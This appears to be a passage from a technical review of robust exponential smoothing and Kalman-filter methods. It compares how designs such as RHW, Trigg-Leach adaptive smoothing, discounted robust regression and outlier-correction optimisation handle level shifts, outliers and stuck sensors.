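
The rule that waits before adjusting does better than ordinary smoothing even when the level shifts, because it then moves the whole distance at once, while ordinary smoothing needs many steps. RHW instead moves a little at every observation, with no step that determines whether the level has shifted.

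Two outliers in a row make the quicker version of the rule jump to a wrong level, and it must then wait again before it jumps back. Right after a jump, the level is based on only two or three observations, so its noise variance is 0.5 or 0.33, compared with 0.18 in steady smoothing at $\alpha = 0.3$. The rule also needs a sound scale estimate to identify surprising observations. If that estimate collapses, the rule can lock up as RHW can.

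A filter can check for level changes in older data without waiting, because the later values are already available. *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025) describes the forecasting system in Google's BigQuery database, which looks for step changes by testing whether the forecast errors over the next several points are unusually large. The system then removes the shift from the history, bringing the old data close to the new level before passing them to the forecasting model.

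Choi, Fattahi and colleagues (2026), in *Convexification of Mixed-Integer Quadratic Optimization via Decision Diagrams*, build the decision into Holt's method. They allow a limited number of corrections to the level and the trend, and place them where they most reduce the squared one-step errors over the whole series. The level equation becomes

$$l_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(l_{t-1} + b_{t-1}) + x_t$$

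where $x_t$ is zero except at the chosen times. The same term can deal with either event. If an observation jumps by $D$, a correction of $-\alpha D$ cancels an outlier, while $+(1-\alpha)D$ completes a shift. A shift also needs a correction of $-\beta D$ to the trend, or Holt's method will read the jump as growth. So an outlier uses up one correction from the budget and a shift uses two.

Choi and colleagues applied this to US unemployment claims since 1967, averaged by year (60 values) or by quarter (239 values), with 5, 10 or 15 corrections. They measured how quickly a solver could bound the best solution and did not test forecasts. The method also uses later data to choose its corrections, so at the last observation it has no more information than any other method.

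### Why the fitting criterion hardly notices

Slow recovery from a past level shift does little to push the parameter search toward a larger $\alpha$. The search minimizes the tau-squared scale, whose biweight loss is the same for an error of 20 as for an error of 5, so the criterion depends on how many forecasts were bad but not on how bad they were.

Consider 100 observations with noise of variance 1 and one shift of 20. The figures below are approximate.

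| Method | MSFE | Tau-squared scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 9 | 1.4 |
| RHW, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 27 | 1.8 |
| RHW, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 18 | 1.8 |

The filter's slow recovery triples the MSFE but raises the tau-squared scale by only about a quarter. Doubling $\alpha$ would shorten the recovery from 16 observations to 9 and cut the MSFE by a third. It would leave the tau-squared scale unchanged, because the extra noise in all the other forecasts would cancel the gain from avoiding a few bad ones.

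This insensitivity is partly useful because, as an earlier calculation showed, a single shift can make the $\alpha$ that minimizes the MSFE too large for the rest of the series. But a user who compares methods or settings by the tau-squared scale will not learn that one of them was far off for a year. The MSFE or the mean absolute error over the observations after known shifts would show it.

### Letting the smoothing parameter change

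An older answer is to raise $\alpha$ when the forecasts go wrong and lower it when they are good. Trigg and Leach proposed the best-known version in 1967. It smooths the forecast errors and their absolute values separately and uses the ratio as the smoothing parameter:

$$P_t = \phi r_t + (1-\phi)P_{t-1}, \qquad Q_t = \phi |r_t| + (1-\phi)Q_{t-1}, \qquad \alpha_t = \left|\frac{P_t}{Q_t}\right|$$

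If positive and negative errors alternate, they cancel in $P_t$ but not in $Q_t$, so $\alpha_t$ is small. If the errors all have the same sign, $\alpha_t$ approaches 1.

With $\phi = 0.2$ and ordinary noise beforehand, $P$ is near 0 and $Q$ near 0.8. An error of 20 then gives $P = 4$, $Q = 4.64$ and $\alpha_t = 0.86$. After a real shift, the gap falls to 2.8 at once and to 0.3 at the next observation, for a total error of 23, compared with 67 for ordinary smoothing.

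The same response works badly after a single outlier, raising the level 17.2 too high. The next observation is normal, so its error is −17.2, which almost exactly cancels the smoothed outlier in $P$. The smoothing parameter drops to 0.03, so the level stays 16.6 too high when it should come down. The later errors add up to 52, against 20 for ordinary smoothing and 2 for RHW. Even when the noise is normal and the level is constant, the ratio keeps changing and averages roughly a third.

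Jun (1992), in *A Design of Adaptive Exponential Smoothing Using a Change Detection Statistic*, replaced the two smoothed errors with a statistic designed to detect a lasting change of level. Jun took the last 40 observations of a standard series from Box and Jenkins, added between one and nine random level changes of various sizes, and made 100 series for each combination. The table gives the mean squared error of each older method divided by that of Jun's, so a value above 1 means Jun's method had the smaller error.

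| Level changes added | Variance of their size | Ordinary smoothing | Trigg and Leach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.53 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.67 | 1.14 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.94 | 1.25 |

Jun's method beat ordinary smoothing nearly everywhere, and it beat Trigg and Leach's method when changes were frequent and large. With a single change, Trigg and Leach's method did better than Jun's at every size of change. The test favoured the adaptive methods in two ways. Every disturbance Jun added was a lasting change, so no method lost accuracy by reacting to an outlier. Jun also set the constant parameter for ordinary smoothing at about 0.23, based on the first 60 observations, before any changes were added. A forecaster who expected nine shifts in 40 periods would have picked a larger value.

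Gelper and colleagues mention a different adaptive method, which Taylor published in 2004, as a way to deal with shifts. Smooth transition exponential smoothing makes the smoothing parameter a logistic function of a variable that the user picks, for example the squared forecast error:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\theta_0 + \theta_1 r_t^2)}$$

The data determine $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$. A large error reduces $\alpha_t$ if $\theta_1$ is positive, which is right for outliers, and raises it if $\theta_1$ is negative, which is right for level shifts. So the method can learn either response, but the sign of $\theta_1$ depends on whether the fitting sample contains outliers or shifts.

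In Taylor's simulations, the fitting sample and the test period each contained an outlier or a level shift. The method did well when both contained the same kind of event, but failed when the fitting sample contained an outlier and the test period a shift. The table shows how bad this mismatch can be. It gives the squared error that each version adds after the day of an event of size 20, with $\theta_0 = 0.85$, so that $\alpha_t$ is 0.3 for small errors, and $\theta_1$ equal to 0.02 or −0.02.

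| Method | One outlier | Level shift |
|---|---|---|
| Constant $\alpha = 0.3$ | 71 | 384 |
| Fitted to outliers, $\theta_1 = 0.02$ | 0 | about 400 at every observation |
| Fitted to shifts, $\theta_1 = -0.02$ | 400 | 0 |

The version fitted to outliers reduces $\alpha_t$ to 0.00014 when the error is 20, so in effect it rejects outliers outright. After a shift the error stays near 20 and $\alpha_t$ stays tiny, so the method needs about 245 observations to close the first unit of the gap. The version fitted to shifts follows an outlier completely, but its mistake is limited because it returns to the old level one observation later.

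Taylor also applied the method to the 1,428 monthly series of the M3 competition and judged the results encouraging. Series of that length often contain only one or two large events, which then determine the sign of $\theta_1$. When a series contains both types of event, they pull $\theta_1$ in opposite directions and $\alpha$ stays nearly constant. The method therefore suits series in which one type is known to dominate. Because the squared error cannot distinguish the two types, a planner could also choose a variable that does, such as an indicator for announced promotions.

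### Recent methods for telling shifts from outliers online

Newer work mostly treats the question as a classification problem and accepts a short delay. *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* (Chen and Wu, 2025) separates lasting changes from short runs of abnormal values after which the series returns to normal. The user sets the maximum length of such a run. At each new observation, the method updates the probabilities of when the latest run and the latest lasting change occurred.

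Chen and Wu tested it on 1,000 simulated series of 1,000 observations. The lasting changes were at least four noise standard deviations in size, and the abnormal runs lasted one or four observations. The table shows how well three methods found the lasting changes. Precision is the share of reported changes that were real, and recall is the share of real changes that were reported.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Share of abnormal runs mistaken for lasting changes |
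|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian change detection with no outlier category | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Joint estimation of parameters and outliers | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Chen and Wu | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

A detector that models only lasting changes finds nearly all of them but also reports most outliers as changes. Adding a category for outliers removes most of these false reports without losing real changes. Chen and Wu tested this under favourable conditions, with the maximum length of an outlier run set to its true value of four. Their method raises an alert only after five observations at the new level, so the average delays they report, which are below one observation, cannot include this wait.

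Here it takes at least five high values in a row to identify a level change, because four could still be a temporary disturbance. By the same reasoning, a forecaster can set the waiting time to one observation more than the longest disturbance plausible for the series.

Klymenko's detector waits 40 readings after the first alarm, then compares the median of the latest nine with the median of nine from before the alarm. If the two medians differ by less than two noise standard deviations and the alarm came from a few isolated values, it classifies the event as corrupted data. If the difference is larger, it tests for a real change or a faulty sensor. Of 2,942 simulated events, it detected 96% and gave the right cause for 91% of those, with one false alarm in about 16,000 readings.

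The detector had more trouble with real data. When Klymenko added the same types of event to recorded industrial signals, it found 81% of them and identified the right cause for 85% of those, with one false alarm per 1,000 readings. On a public benchmark from a water-circulation rig, it found 32 of 33 faults but raised 46 false alarms per hour, or roughly one per 78 readings. A simple rule based on the rolling mean and standard deviation raised 11 per hour.

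Both methods assume plentiful data. Forty readings take 40 seconds on Klymenko's equipment but more than three years in a monthly sales series. *Sequential Outlier Detection in Non-Stationary Time Series* (2025) points out that false alarms accumulate over a long record when a program tests every reading from a fast sensor. The paper also drops the usual tests' assumption of a constant mean.

Change detection and robust updating work better together. Duran-Martin's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025), combined a filter that gives outliers less weight with a detector that estimates how long ago the last change happened. On simulated regression data with heavy-tailed noise and abrupt changes, the same detector without the robust filter split the series into too many segments because it mistook extreme values for changes.

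But more adaptation does not always help. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (2026) compared anomaly detectors that keep updating as data arrive with detectors that stay fixed after initial training. On real data the fixed ones were more accurate on average, though the leading methods did not differ significantly on isolated outliers. These detectors flag anomalies and do not forecast, so the result is not direct evidence about smoothing, but it is a reason to test any adaptive rule against a constant parameter on the series it is meant for.

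## What other robust designs exist, and do they avoid these failures?

Several other designs cannot lock up, and some follow a level shift faster than RHW. But all the ones that withstand two outliers in a row adapt to a shift more slowly than ordinary smoothing. Designs that fit the whole series at once can correct a mistake when later data arrive, but this does not help at the latest observation, where the forecasts start, because no later data exist yet.

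### Smoothing as discounted regression

The ordinary level, as noted earlier, minimises a discounted sum of squares. Cipra's 1992 method replaces the squares with a robust loss:

$$l_t = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{i=1}^{t} (1-\alpha)^{t-i}\rho\!\left(\frac{y_i-\theta}{\sigma}\right)$$

The solution is a weighted average of the observations. Each observation is weighted by its discount and by $w_i = \psi(x_i)/x_i$, where $x_i$ is its distance from the level in scale units. With Huber's function, $w_i$ is 1 up to a distance of $k$ and $k/|x_i|$ beyond it, so at $k = 2$ an observation 20 units away has $w_i = 0.1$.

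These weights depend on the current level, so every new observation changes all the old ones. Cipra avoided the recalculation by fixing each weight when its observation arrives, based on the one-step forecast error. The method then needs only two running sums:

$$N_t = (1-\alpha)N_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad Y_t = (1-\alpha)Y_{t-1} + w_t y_t, \qquad l_t = \frac{Y_t}{N_t}$$

The level therefore moves by a fraction $w_t/N_t$ of the forecast error. In a calm period at $\alpha = 0.3$, $N$ is 3.33 and the fraction is 0.3. An outlier of 20 gets a weight of only 0.1, so $N$ falls to 2.43 and the level moves by 0.82, compared with 0.69 for RHW. The next ordinary observation moves the level by 37% of its error, because the past observations now have less total weight.

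This makes lock-up much milder. If the filter gives every recent observation a low weight, $N$ shrinks too, and only the relative weights matter. In the earlier example of a sensor that sticks for 50 readings and returns 5 units higher, this method closes half the gap after 14 readings, compared with 38 for RHW. After a shift of 20, the gap falls below 1 after 10 observations instead of 16. Both comparisons assume the biweight scale with $\lambda_\sigma = 0.2$. A scale of zero would still stop the method from updating, because every new error would get zero weight.

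If the weights are fixed, the first observation after a level shift keeps its low weight even when the next ten confirm the shift. With recalculated weights and a correct, fixed scale of 1, the level moves by only 0.9 after the first observation at the new level, but by 18.1 in total after the second, when 51% of the discounted weight lies on the new level. The gap to the new level falls below 1 after four observations, faster than with ordinary smoothing. However, two outliers in a row also make the level jump, although the next normal observation brings it back to within 1.1 of its old value.

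*Robust exponential smoothing* also covers absolute loss, which turns the level into a discounted median. At $\alpha = 0.3$, one surprising value has no effect on this median, but a second in a row makes it jump.

Croux and colleagues keep the weights fixed to save computing time on long series. But at $\alpha = 0.3$, observations at least 20 periods old have less than 0.1% of the total weight, so a program could store the last 20 values and recalculate only their weights each time. Neither Croux and colleagues nor Cipra and Hanzák compared forecasts from fixed and recalculated weights.

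### The numerical instability and its repair

For a series with a trend, the method fits a line $a + Fi$ to the observations, with the same discounting. Cipra's recursion updates a 2×2 matrix using the matrix inversion lemma, a formula for adjusting an inverse without recomputing it. In 2008, Croux and colleagues showed that a denominator in this formula can become very small and that the resulting rounding errors accumulate.

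In one of their artificial series, the smoothed values jumped far away from the data. In another, nothing looked wrong, but the smoothed values drifted away from those of a more stable calculation, and the gap was visible from about the 80th observation. Simple smoothing avoids this problem because its matrix is a single number.

Their repaired recursion avoids the matrix inverse by keeping five running sums. At each step, the program multiplies every sum by $1-\alpha$ and then adds one new term:

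| Sum | New term |
|---|---|
| $N^c$ | $w_t$ |
| $N^y$ | $w_t y_t$ |
| $N^x$ | $w_t t$ |
| $N^{xx}$ | $w_t t^2$ |
| $N^{xy}$ | $w_t t y_t$ |

The slope and intercept follow directly:

$$F_t = \frac{N^c N^{xy} - N^x N^y}{N^c N^{xx} - (N^x)^2}, \qquad a_t = \frac{N^y - F_t N^x}{N^c}$$

The 2008 paper has two errors that affect implementations. It multiplies the old sums by the smoothing parameter instead of one minus that parameter. It also gives $a_t$ as the level, but $a_t$ is the height of the line at time 0, so the level at time $t$ is $a_t + F_t t$.

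Croux and colleagues compared the versions on 1,000 simulated series for each type of noise. They made each forecast after 200 observations, with a smoothing parameter of 0.3 throughout. The table gives the one-step MSFE.

| Method | Clean | 5% symmetric outliers | 5% one-sided outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Holt-Winters | 1.62 | 8.65 | 43.78 |
| Cipra's recursion | 2.47 | 24.42 | 106.63 |
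| Repaired recursion | 1.65 | 2.38 | 7.95 |
| Repaired, with robust start and scale | 1.64 | 2.08 | 3.03 |

Cipra's recursion had a larger MSFE than the classical method even on series with outliers. But the tau-squared scale of its forecast errors, which discounts very large errors, was smaller, at 1.65 against 1.84 for symmetric outliers. The recursion therefore probably broke down badly on a minority of series and worked well on the rest. The robust starting values and scale matter most for one-sided outliers, where they cut the MSFE of the repaired recursion by more than half.

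Discounted regression also has only one parameter for both level and trend. A parameter of 0.3 corresponds to Holt's method with $\alpha = 0.51$ and $\beta = 0.18$, and the forecaster cannot change $\alpha$ without changing $\beta$.

Cipra and Hanzák removed this advantage in their simulations by giving Holt's method the matching pair of values, and clipping still did better when a series had both a trend and outliers. The repaired regression's MSFE was 9% higher than clipping's when the outliers were symmetric and 19% higher when they were one-sided. Without a trend, the two methods were almost equal. The regression may do worse on trending series because it gives extra weight to the observations just after an outlier, which makes the estimated slope noisier.

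### Clipping inside a Kalman filter

Cipra and Hanzák started from the ordinary Kalman filter, which repeats three calculations for a wandering level:

$$K_t = \frac{P_t}{P_t + R}, \qquad l_t = l_{t-1} + K_t r_t, \qquad P_{t+1} = (1-K_t)P_t + Q$$

Here $P_t$ is the variance of the level estimate before observation $t$, $R$ is the variance of the noise and $Q$ is the variance of the level's own steps. The fraction $K_t$, called the gain, settles at a constant, and from then on the filter is simple exponential smoothing with $\alpha$ equal to that constant. Cipra and Hanzák clip the error in the second calculation and leave the other two alone:

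$$l_t = l_{t-1} + K_t\,\hat\sigma\,\psi\!\left(\frac{r_t}{\hat\sigma}\right)$$

This is the error-correction form of the RHW update, with the steady gain as $\alpha$. The trend and seasonal updates match in the same way.

The only remaining difference is that Cipra and Hanzák clip with the scale from the previous step. With the same biweight scale and $\lambda_\sigma = 0.2$, RHW at $k = 2$ gives exactly the same results as their filter with a limit of 2.28. The Kalman version therefore has the same lock-up and slow response to level shifts.

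The Kalman form does provide a justification for clipping. Let $L$ be the true level and $l^*$ the ordinary Kalman estimate, which under normal noise is the mean of $L$ given the data. For any other estimate $\tilde l$ from the same data, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$E(\tilde l - L)^2 = E(\tilde l - l^*)^2 + E(l^* - L)^2$$

The choice of $\tilde l$ affects only the first part. If a rule limits how far the level may move in one step, the best estimate is the permitted value closest to $l^*$. Clipping gives this estimate by making the full ordinary move when it is within the limit and moving the level by exactly the limit otherwise.

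The proof assumes normal noise without outliers. It shows that clipping is the most accurate way to obey a limit on clean data, but not that a limit is the best response to outliers. It also covers only one step, because after a clipped update the next forecast is no longer the exact Kalman forecast.

Clipping also leaves the variance $P_t$ unchanged. After ten clipped observations in a row, the filter therefore applies the same gain to the next one as it would in a calm period, even though its level estimate could be far off.

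### A weighted-likelihood moving average

A filter in Duran-Martin's thesis changes the variance too. It treats a surprising observation as a noisier measurement by dividing the noise variance by the square of a weight:

$$w_t = \left(1 + \frac{r_t^2}{c^2}\right)^{-1/2}, \qquad K_t = \frac{P_t}{P_t + R/w_t^2}$$

The constant $c$ sets the size of error at which the assumed noise variance doubles. The filter replaces $R$ with $R/w_t^2$ and leaves the rest of the Kalman recursion unchanged. So when it largely ignores an observation, $P_t$ grows and the next observation gets a larger gain.

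The table shows how far a single error moves the level when the noise variance is 1, the steady gain is 0.3 and $c = 4$, the value used in one of the thesis's regression experiments.

| Forecast error | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 30.00 |
| RHW | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Weighted likelihood | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

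The response is largest for an error of about 5 and then falls towards zero, as with the Student's t score described earlier. Duran-Martin proves that a single observation, however extreme, can change the estimate and its stated uncertainty only by a limited amount, whereas the ordinary Kalman filter has no such limit.

The thesis tests the robust moving average on daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 2019 to 2024, which include a few erroneous values. It sets $c = 0.05$, $R = 1$ and $q = 0.01$. The formulas use $q$ as a standard deviation, but $q$ must be a variance to give a steady gain of 0.095, the value chosen for the ordinary average in the same comparison. The ordinary average jumped at the erroneous values, the robust one did not, and the two were close elsewhere. The thesis shows this in plots and reports no forecast errors for this experiment.

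These settings would also discount real events. For a one-day fall of 13%, as in March 2020, the gain would drop from 0.095 to about 0.013.

This filter has no running scale estimate, so it cannot lock up the way RHW does. In the stuck-sensor example, it closes half the gap after four readings. But the user has to choose $c$ in the units of the data, and nothing adjusts it if the noise grows.

The filter adapts to a level shift of 20 more slowly than RHW. The first observation after the shift moves the level by only 0.3. Over the next ten observations, the variance $P_t$ rises from 0.43 to 1.24 and the gap to the new level slowly shrinks, both of which increase the gain. The gap falls below 1 after 20 observations, compared with 16 for RHW. Large shifts take much longer because the filter gives less weight to larger errors. A shift of 100 takes about 90 observations, compared with 31 for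 RHW. The thesis does not test the moving average on level shifts, though it pairs the filter with a change detector in the regression experiment described earlier.

The filter adds negligible computing time. In a simulated task of tracking a moving object, it ran as fast as the ordinary Kalman filter. Two other robust filters, which repeat their calculations several times per observation, took between 1.2 and 5.3 times as long.

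These filters all treat high and low errors alike, so none is designed to remove the bias from one-sided outliers. Yu, Xiu and Palomar (2025), in *Robust Filtering and Learning in State-Space Models*, assume a noise distribution with a different tail on each side. With their asymmetry parameter at 0.2, a high observation pulls on the estimate a quarter as strongly as a low one at the same distance, whatever that distance is.

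The same parameter also fixes the share of noise below the centre of the distribution at 20%. The model therefore suits consistently skewed noise better than symmetric noise with an occasional promotion. The more exact version of the filter reprocesses the whole history at every step, and a faster version approximates it for real-time use.

### Fitting the whole series at once

Later observations help to judge a surprising value, but even complete data do not settle what happened. *Comments on "Challenges of cellwise outliers"* (2026) notes that any contaminated series could have come from several outlier processes. A lasting rise halfway through 100 observations, for example, could be one level shift or 50 consecutive outliers. The paper says robust procedures should describe the outliers parsimoniously and bound their effects, and concludes that no fully satisfactory procedure exists.

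#### Smoothing cells

Abrami and colleagues replace the recursion with many overlapping local fits, which they call cells. The cell for time $t$ covers the observations from $t-K$ to $t+K$. It fits a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern that evolve without shocks inside the window, by minimising a weighted sum of absolute errors. The weights decrease in both directions from the centre. With absolute errors, an outlier affects the fit no more than an observation slightly above the fit with the same weight.

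A second penalty links neighbouring cells. It grows with the squared difference between the components at time $t+1$ and those at time $t$ carried forward one step. The whole problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum, as it can in ordinary parameter fitting. But it is much larger, since ten years of monthly data involve roughly 1,700 unknowns instead of three smoothing parameters and a set of starting values.

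The method forecasts by simulating many possible futures from the last fitted components, drawing the shocks and errors from those it found in the past. The resulting prediction intervals can be wider on one side than the other.

Abrami and colleagues tested the method on a public series of Twitter user engagement with seasonal patterns, changing noise and many outliers. Ordinary Holt-Winters forecast sharp growth, while the cells correctly forecast a decline. They report an average percentage error five times smaller for the cells. This is only one series, and the comparison on it does not include RHW.

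Their synthetic series contains level shifts, and they also ran RHW on it, but with a starting scale and a $\lambda_\sigma$ so small that a long burn-in was likely. The paper plots the results but reports no error values, so it gives little evidence about how quickly the cells follow a shift.

At the latest observation, the window has data only on its past side. If the link between cells is weak and the weights fall off as in smoothing with $\alpha = 0.3$, the last level is the discounted median described earlier. It does not respond to the first value after a shift and jumps at the second. A stronger link makes the response more gradual. The method has no recursive update, so each new value requires solving the problem again, at least for the recent part of the series.

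#### Exponential smoothing with outlier correction

*Solving Convex Quadratic Optimization with Indicators Over Structured Graphs*, by Bhathena and three co-authors, keeps the smoothing equation but lets the optimiser subtract a correction $o_t$ from any observation, at a fixed price. With $x_t$ as the smoothed series, the method minimises

$$\sum_t (y_t - x_t - o_t)^2 + \sum_t \lambda_t z_t + \mu_1\sum_t\big(\alpha(y_t-o_t) + (1-\alpha)x_{t-1} - x_t\big)^2 + \mu_2\sum_t o_t^2$$

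The variable $z_t$ is 0 or 1, and $o_t$ must be zero unless $z_t = 1$. Each correction therefore adds a penalty of $\lambda_t$, whatever its size. The third term penalises departures from the smoothing equation, and the last term is tiny and keeps the calculation stable.

On the series of network traffic to a cloud server, the paper reports these mean squared errors:

| $\alpha$ | Simple smoothing | With outlier correction |
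|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.89 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 9.87 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 25.70 | 0.22 |

The paper calls these forecast errors, but as calculated earlier, cleaning the history cannot produce a gain this large. The reason may be that the objective's first term compares $y_t$ with a smoothed value that already uses $y_t$, and a corrected observation adds almost nothing to the sum. The smoothed series also does not have to obey the smoothing equation exactly, which may be why the corrected error is smallest at $\alpha = 0.05$, where ordinary smoothing lags most.

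At the latest observation, the method works like a rejection rule. If we hold the earlier smoothed values fixed, accepting an error of $r$ adds $(1-\alpha)^2r^2\mu_1/(1+\mu_1)$ to the objective, and correcting it adds $\lambda$. At $\alpha = 0.3$, $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\lambda = 4$, the method rejects every error above about 4.

After a level shift, the optimiser can either keep correcting the new observations, with a penalty of $\lambda$ each, or move the smoothed series to the new level, with a one-off penalty. It tends to correct the first few observations and move to the new level once enough have arrived, when it can also reverse its earlier corrections. The delay grows with the size of the shift, and forecasts made during it are as wrong as those from a filter that rejects large errors. The traffic example does not score level shifts separately.

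Problems with on/off variables are usually hard because the number of combinations doubles with every observation. Here each smoothed value interacts only with its neighbours, so the algorithm can safely discard most combinations. In tests on five real series with three values of $\alpha$ each, it took 54 seconds on average for 1,000 observations. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, exceeded the one-hour limit on series longer than 500 observations. A forecaster has to repeat the calculation after every new value, which is feasible for one series with a value every five minutes. However, updating 100,000 series of length 1,000 would take about 62 days on one processor.

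#### Mean-shift penalties

Shankar and colleagues add a separate shift to each observation in the Kalman filter's model and penalise every nonzero shift. The fit alternates between two steps. The first estimates the model's parameters with the flagged observations treated as missing. The second flags every observation whose standardised error, adjusted for the expected error variance, exceeds a threshold.

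This usually converges in 10 to 20 rounds, each taking about as much computation as an ordinary fit. The method repeats the procedure for 20 or more thresholds and selects one with an information criterion, so the total computation can reach that of several hundred ordinary fits. That is acceptable for parameters that a forecaster updates once a month or once a year.

Cleaned parameters alone do not protect the forecasts. In one experiment, Shankar and colleagues simulated objects moving in a plane, displaced up to 20% of the positions by 5 units, and added outliers at the same rate to the 20 test observations. They scored each forecast against the clean position. An ordinary Kalman filter gave larger errors with the cleaned parameters than with the classical estimates.

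The estimated noise variances explain why. With 15% outliers, the classical method estimated them at about 2.3, while the robust fit correctly estimated about 0.4. The classical filter therefore gave every observation a low gain, including the outliers. The filter with the correct variances had a high gain and followed the outliers much further.

The same thing happens in the earlier wandering-level example, where outliers of 20 in 5% of observations lower the best $\alpha$ from 0.36 to 0.09. If such outliers continue and the filter does not clip, the MSFE for a clean next value is 5.9 at $\alpha = 0.36$ and 3.2 at $\alpha = 0.09$. A forecaster who estimates the parameters robustly should therefore also use a robust update if such outliers will continue.

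For new data, Shankar and colleagues recommend a filter that rejects any observation more than about 2.6 standard deviations from its forecast (the limit for a single series). To avoid rejecting long runs of good observations, the filter also doubles the variance $P_t$ after every rejection, which quickly widens the range it accepts.

With noise variance 1 and a steady gain of 0.3, the same filter without doubling would reject the first 458 observations after a level shift of 20. With doubling, it rejects seven and moves almost all the way to the new level at the eighth. A shift of 100 takes 13 observations. The waiting time grows only with the logarithm of the shift, but for the same reason the filter accepts the eighth in a run of outliers of size 20.

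On real animal-tracking data, the filter's MSFE was between 0.45 and 0.70 times the classical one for a polar bear, a seal and a blue whale, whose satellite positions contained outliers, but 1.70 times for a cat with accurate GPS positions. These ratios are rough because the test sets had at most 28 observations each. Still, the result for the cat suggests that rejection can increase forecast error on clean data by far more than the few percent that RHW lost in simulations. The paper does not test lasting changes in level and leaves shocks to the underlying state for future work.

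### The designs side by side

The next table shows how the methods that can run online perform on the same noise-free tests, all with a steady gain of 0.3. RHW and the regression with fixed weights use $k = 2$ and the biweight scale with $\lambda_\sigma = 0.2$. The regression with recalculated weights uses $k = 2$ and a fixed scale of 1, and the weighted-likelihood average uses $c = 4$. The shift column gives the sum of the absolute forecast errors from the first day of a shift of 20. The outlier columns give the sum of those after one or two outliers of 20. The last column gives the number of readings needed to close half the gap in the stuck-sensor example.

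| Method | Shift of 20 | One outlier | Two outliers | Stuck sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 67 | 20 | 34 | 2 |
| RHW, or the clipped Kalman filter | 176 | 2 | 5 | 38 |
| Discounted regression, fixed weights | 113 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Discounted regression, recalculated weights | 44 | 2 | 21 | 2 |
| Weighted-likelihood average | 239 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Rejection with variance doubling | 161 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

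The tests favour rejection, because without noise a filter never rejects a good observation by mistake. The filters without a running scale are also given the correct noise variance. Only the regression with recalculated weights follows the shift faster than ordinary smoothing, because it accepts the second surprising value, which is a mistake when that value is another outlier.

The last table compares how the published methods work in practice.

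| Design | Works online? | Cost | At the latest observation | Tests on level shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired discounted regression | Yes | Five running sums | Gives a large error less weight | None |
| RHW, or the clipped Kalman filter | Yes | One extra number to store | Clips a large error | None in the simulations |
| Weighted-likelihood average | Yes | Same as a Kalman filter | Almost ignores a very large error | Only in a regression, with a change detector |
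| Smoothing cells | No, needs a new fit | One large convex problem | Limits the pull of any one value | One synthetic series, shown in plots |
| Outlier correction | No, needs a new fit | 54 seconds for 1,000 observations | Rejects a large error | No separate score in the traffic example |
| Mean-shift penalties | Filter yes, parameter fit no | Up to several hundred ordinary fits, then one filter step per value | Rejects a large error | None |
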